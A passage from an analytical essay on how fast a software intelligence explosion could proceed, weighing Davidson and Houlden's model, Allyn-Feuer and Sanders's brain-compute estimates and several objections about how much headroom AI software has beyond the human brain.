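The three-year forecast is much less sensitive to the headroom. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, including software progress that is initially eight times as fast as today's, three years of overall progress take about seven and a half months if the headroom is 11 OOMs, about eight months if it is 8, and nearly ten if it is 6. Most of the speed comes from ASARA's arrival, and software doesn't have to get near the ceiling to produce that much progress.

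The exception is the reading in which the distance was 10 OOMs before ASARA and the offsets cut it to 7. ASARA would then arrive with r at 0.97 and 4 OOMs of headroom. Three years' worth of progress would take more than four years, because software would improve much more slowly near the ceiling. On the more consistent reading, offsets of 3 OOMs only lengthen that time from about six months to seven and a half months.

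Davidson and Houlden's variant with weaker starting AI has a higher r (median 1.7) and more headroom (9–19 orders of magnitude) than their main version. The chance of ten years of AI progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, but the chance of three years of progress in one year rose only from 56% to 59%.

Davidson suggested another reason to expect fewer very fast explosions. If r is 4 today and the ceiling is 15 OOMs away, he thinks there is a good chance that r would fall below 1 after only a few OOMs, but in his model it would stay above 1 until software was much closer to the ceiling. If he is right, the model overestimates the chance of very fast explosions even with no offsets.

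### An estimate that counts in both directions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave a 0.4% probability that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost by 2043. As part of their argument, they estimated how much computing power such an AI would need to do one person's work. They started from the brain, as Davidson and Houlden did, but listed reasons for AI to need more compute as well as reasons for it to need less.

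Evolution has had a long time to make brains efficient, and engineers rarely match mature biological systems, such as muscles and photosynthesis, quickly. Early versions of any technology also tend to be poor. But AI has some advantages over the brain. A computer can do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors, where a person uses billions of neurons. An AI working in a call centre doesn't need the parts of a brain that handle smell, athletic reflexes or sex drive. AI also learns from words, which are already a compressed form of experience.

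Allyn-Feuer and Sanders couldn't decide between the two lists, so they gave a 10% chance to each of ten bands. Eight bands cover the range from 4 OOMs below the brain to 4 OOMs above it, and the other two cover everything outside that range. They therefore estimate that AI is equally likely to need more or less compute than a brain.

Two people who looked for reasons on both sides ended up with a symmetrical range, which is some evidence that the way Davidson asked his question affected the answer. But their range can't replace the one for gains beyond the brain, because it covers the compute needed to run an AI, not how efficiently the AI learns. It also covers AI that people might build within 20 years, while the ceiling is about the best software anyone could ever build. Software that copied every useful feature of the brain would do about as well as a brain, so a range for the ceiling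 should extend below the brain only to the extent that software can't match some of the brain's advantages, which is what the offsets measure.

They differ more from Davidson and Houlden in putting the brain's computing power at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP per second. They add about 3 OOMs to the usual figure because it takes a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of one real neuron, and another 2 because a neuron computes all the time to decide whether to fire, not only when it fires. Over about 30 years of learning, this comes to very roughly 1e30 FLOP.

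If a person needs 1e30 FLOP to become an expert and ASARA needs 1e28, ASARA is already 2 OOMs more efficient than the person. The gap changes from plus 4 to minus 2 OOMs, and the headroom falls from 11 OOMs to 5 before any offsets. That 6 OOM reduction is larger than all the offsets combined. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would probably reject the 1e28 figure, because they expect a human-equivalent AI to need 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP of training. With 1e35, the gap would be 5 OOMs and the headroom 12. Someone can therefore be very pessimistic about when AI will arrive and still think that its software could improve a lot after that.

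They also reject the largest of the four offsets. They accept that evolution conditioned human brains in advance, but think a genome of a few billion bits is too small to carry the results of many orders of magnitude more computation than a brain performs. They add that people could pass useful information to AI directly, including what biologists know about the genome.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's stronger argument about human learning is that it happens in sequence. An AI chef that improves its technique after each soufflé can't bake 100 in a row any faster than a person can. Faster computers let the chef learn more from each soufflé but don't speed up the oven. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave AI a 40% chance of getting around this problem by 2043. Such obstacles delay progress without lowering the ceiling. But they also claim that AI is unlikely to need much less of this active learning than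 people do, because evolution has favored faster development in humans, yet they still take far longer to grow up than almost any other animal. If so, the ceiling would be lower for any skill that needs such learning.

### Can anything improve on the first two years?

A reader of Forethought's work argued more specifically that about 13 OOMs of software progress is implausible, because people spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a model of the world, and evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of years. On this view, better schooling would do little to reduce the total learning a person needs.

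If the first two years of a 30-year education can't be shortened, eliminating the compute for the other 28 would reduce the total only to one-fifteenth, a gain of 1.2 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden's range for gains beyond the brain starts at 4 OOMs.

Davidson replied that the reader seemed to accept that learning from the age of five or six could become orders of magnitude more efficient, and that the objection didn't address the brain's shortage of data relative to its number of synapses. The reader agreed that learning at around age ten is probably far from optimal, but put more of the valuable learning in the first two years than other participants did. The reader cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's comparison of young children with chimpanzees as evidence that evolution has nearly finished optimizing learning in those years. Another participant objected that the study behind the comparison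 had set carefully selected chimpanzees against average humans. That participant also doubted that human evolution has settled, and if it hasn't, improvements remain to be found.

A better reply than either of these is that the limit of 1.2 OOMs applies to how little compute AI could use to match a person, while the headroom measures how much more capable AI could become with the same compute. Two years of a brain's computation is about 7e22 FLOP, or 1/150,000 of ASARA's 1e28 FLOP training run. If that early stage is a fixed requirement, nearly all of the run's compute is left for learning that even the reader thinks AI could improve.

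The objection would be strong again if a larger network needed proportionally more compute to get through the same early stage. A company could then avoid repeating the stage by starting each new model from an earlier one's weights, but only if the designs were similar. It would therefore be useful to measure how the compute for early learning grows with network size, which researchers could do with today's models.

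### Much lower limits

A commenter on *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2*, a post about how fast AI could improve itself, expected perhaps 1–3 OOMs of improvement from software alone before progress was blocked. The commenter expected the first few generations to take a few months each and to improve on the previous one by less than a factor of two. Lowering the midpoint of 11 OOMs to 1–3 would require subtracting 8–10 OOMs, about twice the largest combined total of the four human advantages and the hardware offset.

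One could also argue for a low limit by claiming that the brain is already close to the best possible learner. *Brain Efficiency* makes a similar argument about hardware: the brain is close to the practical limits on energy efficiency, so chips have little room to improve after matching it. If the brain were about 6 OOMs short of those limits, chips could improve by about 6 OOMs beyond it. The post doesn't directly address software. Applied to learning, the same reasoning would remove all seven gains beyond the brain and leave only the gap of 2–6 OOMs between ASARA and a person. The midpoint would be 4, lower than in any row of the table of revised totals. This argument requires showing that the gains beyond the brain are illusory, including the gain from more data. It doesn't require human advantages to be hard to copy, and the remaining 4 OOMs are possible only if AI can copy them.

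Davidson and Houlden also mention Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than 1 OOM of algorithmic progress. Human learning advantages can't produce a limit that low, since subtracting 5 OOMs for them still leaves 6 OOMs of headroom. But an explosion can end long before software reaches its ceiling, and a small change in r is enough to cause this in the model. With 11 OOMs of headroom, acceleration stops after 1 OOM if r starts at 1.1 instead of 1.2.

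A shortage of compute for experiments could have the same effect. The model holds compute constant and assumes that extra AI researchers can always make up for some of the shortage. If they can't, research would slow down no matter how far away the ceiling was, and correctly estimating what people do better than machines would change the forecast little.
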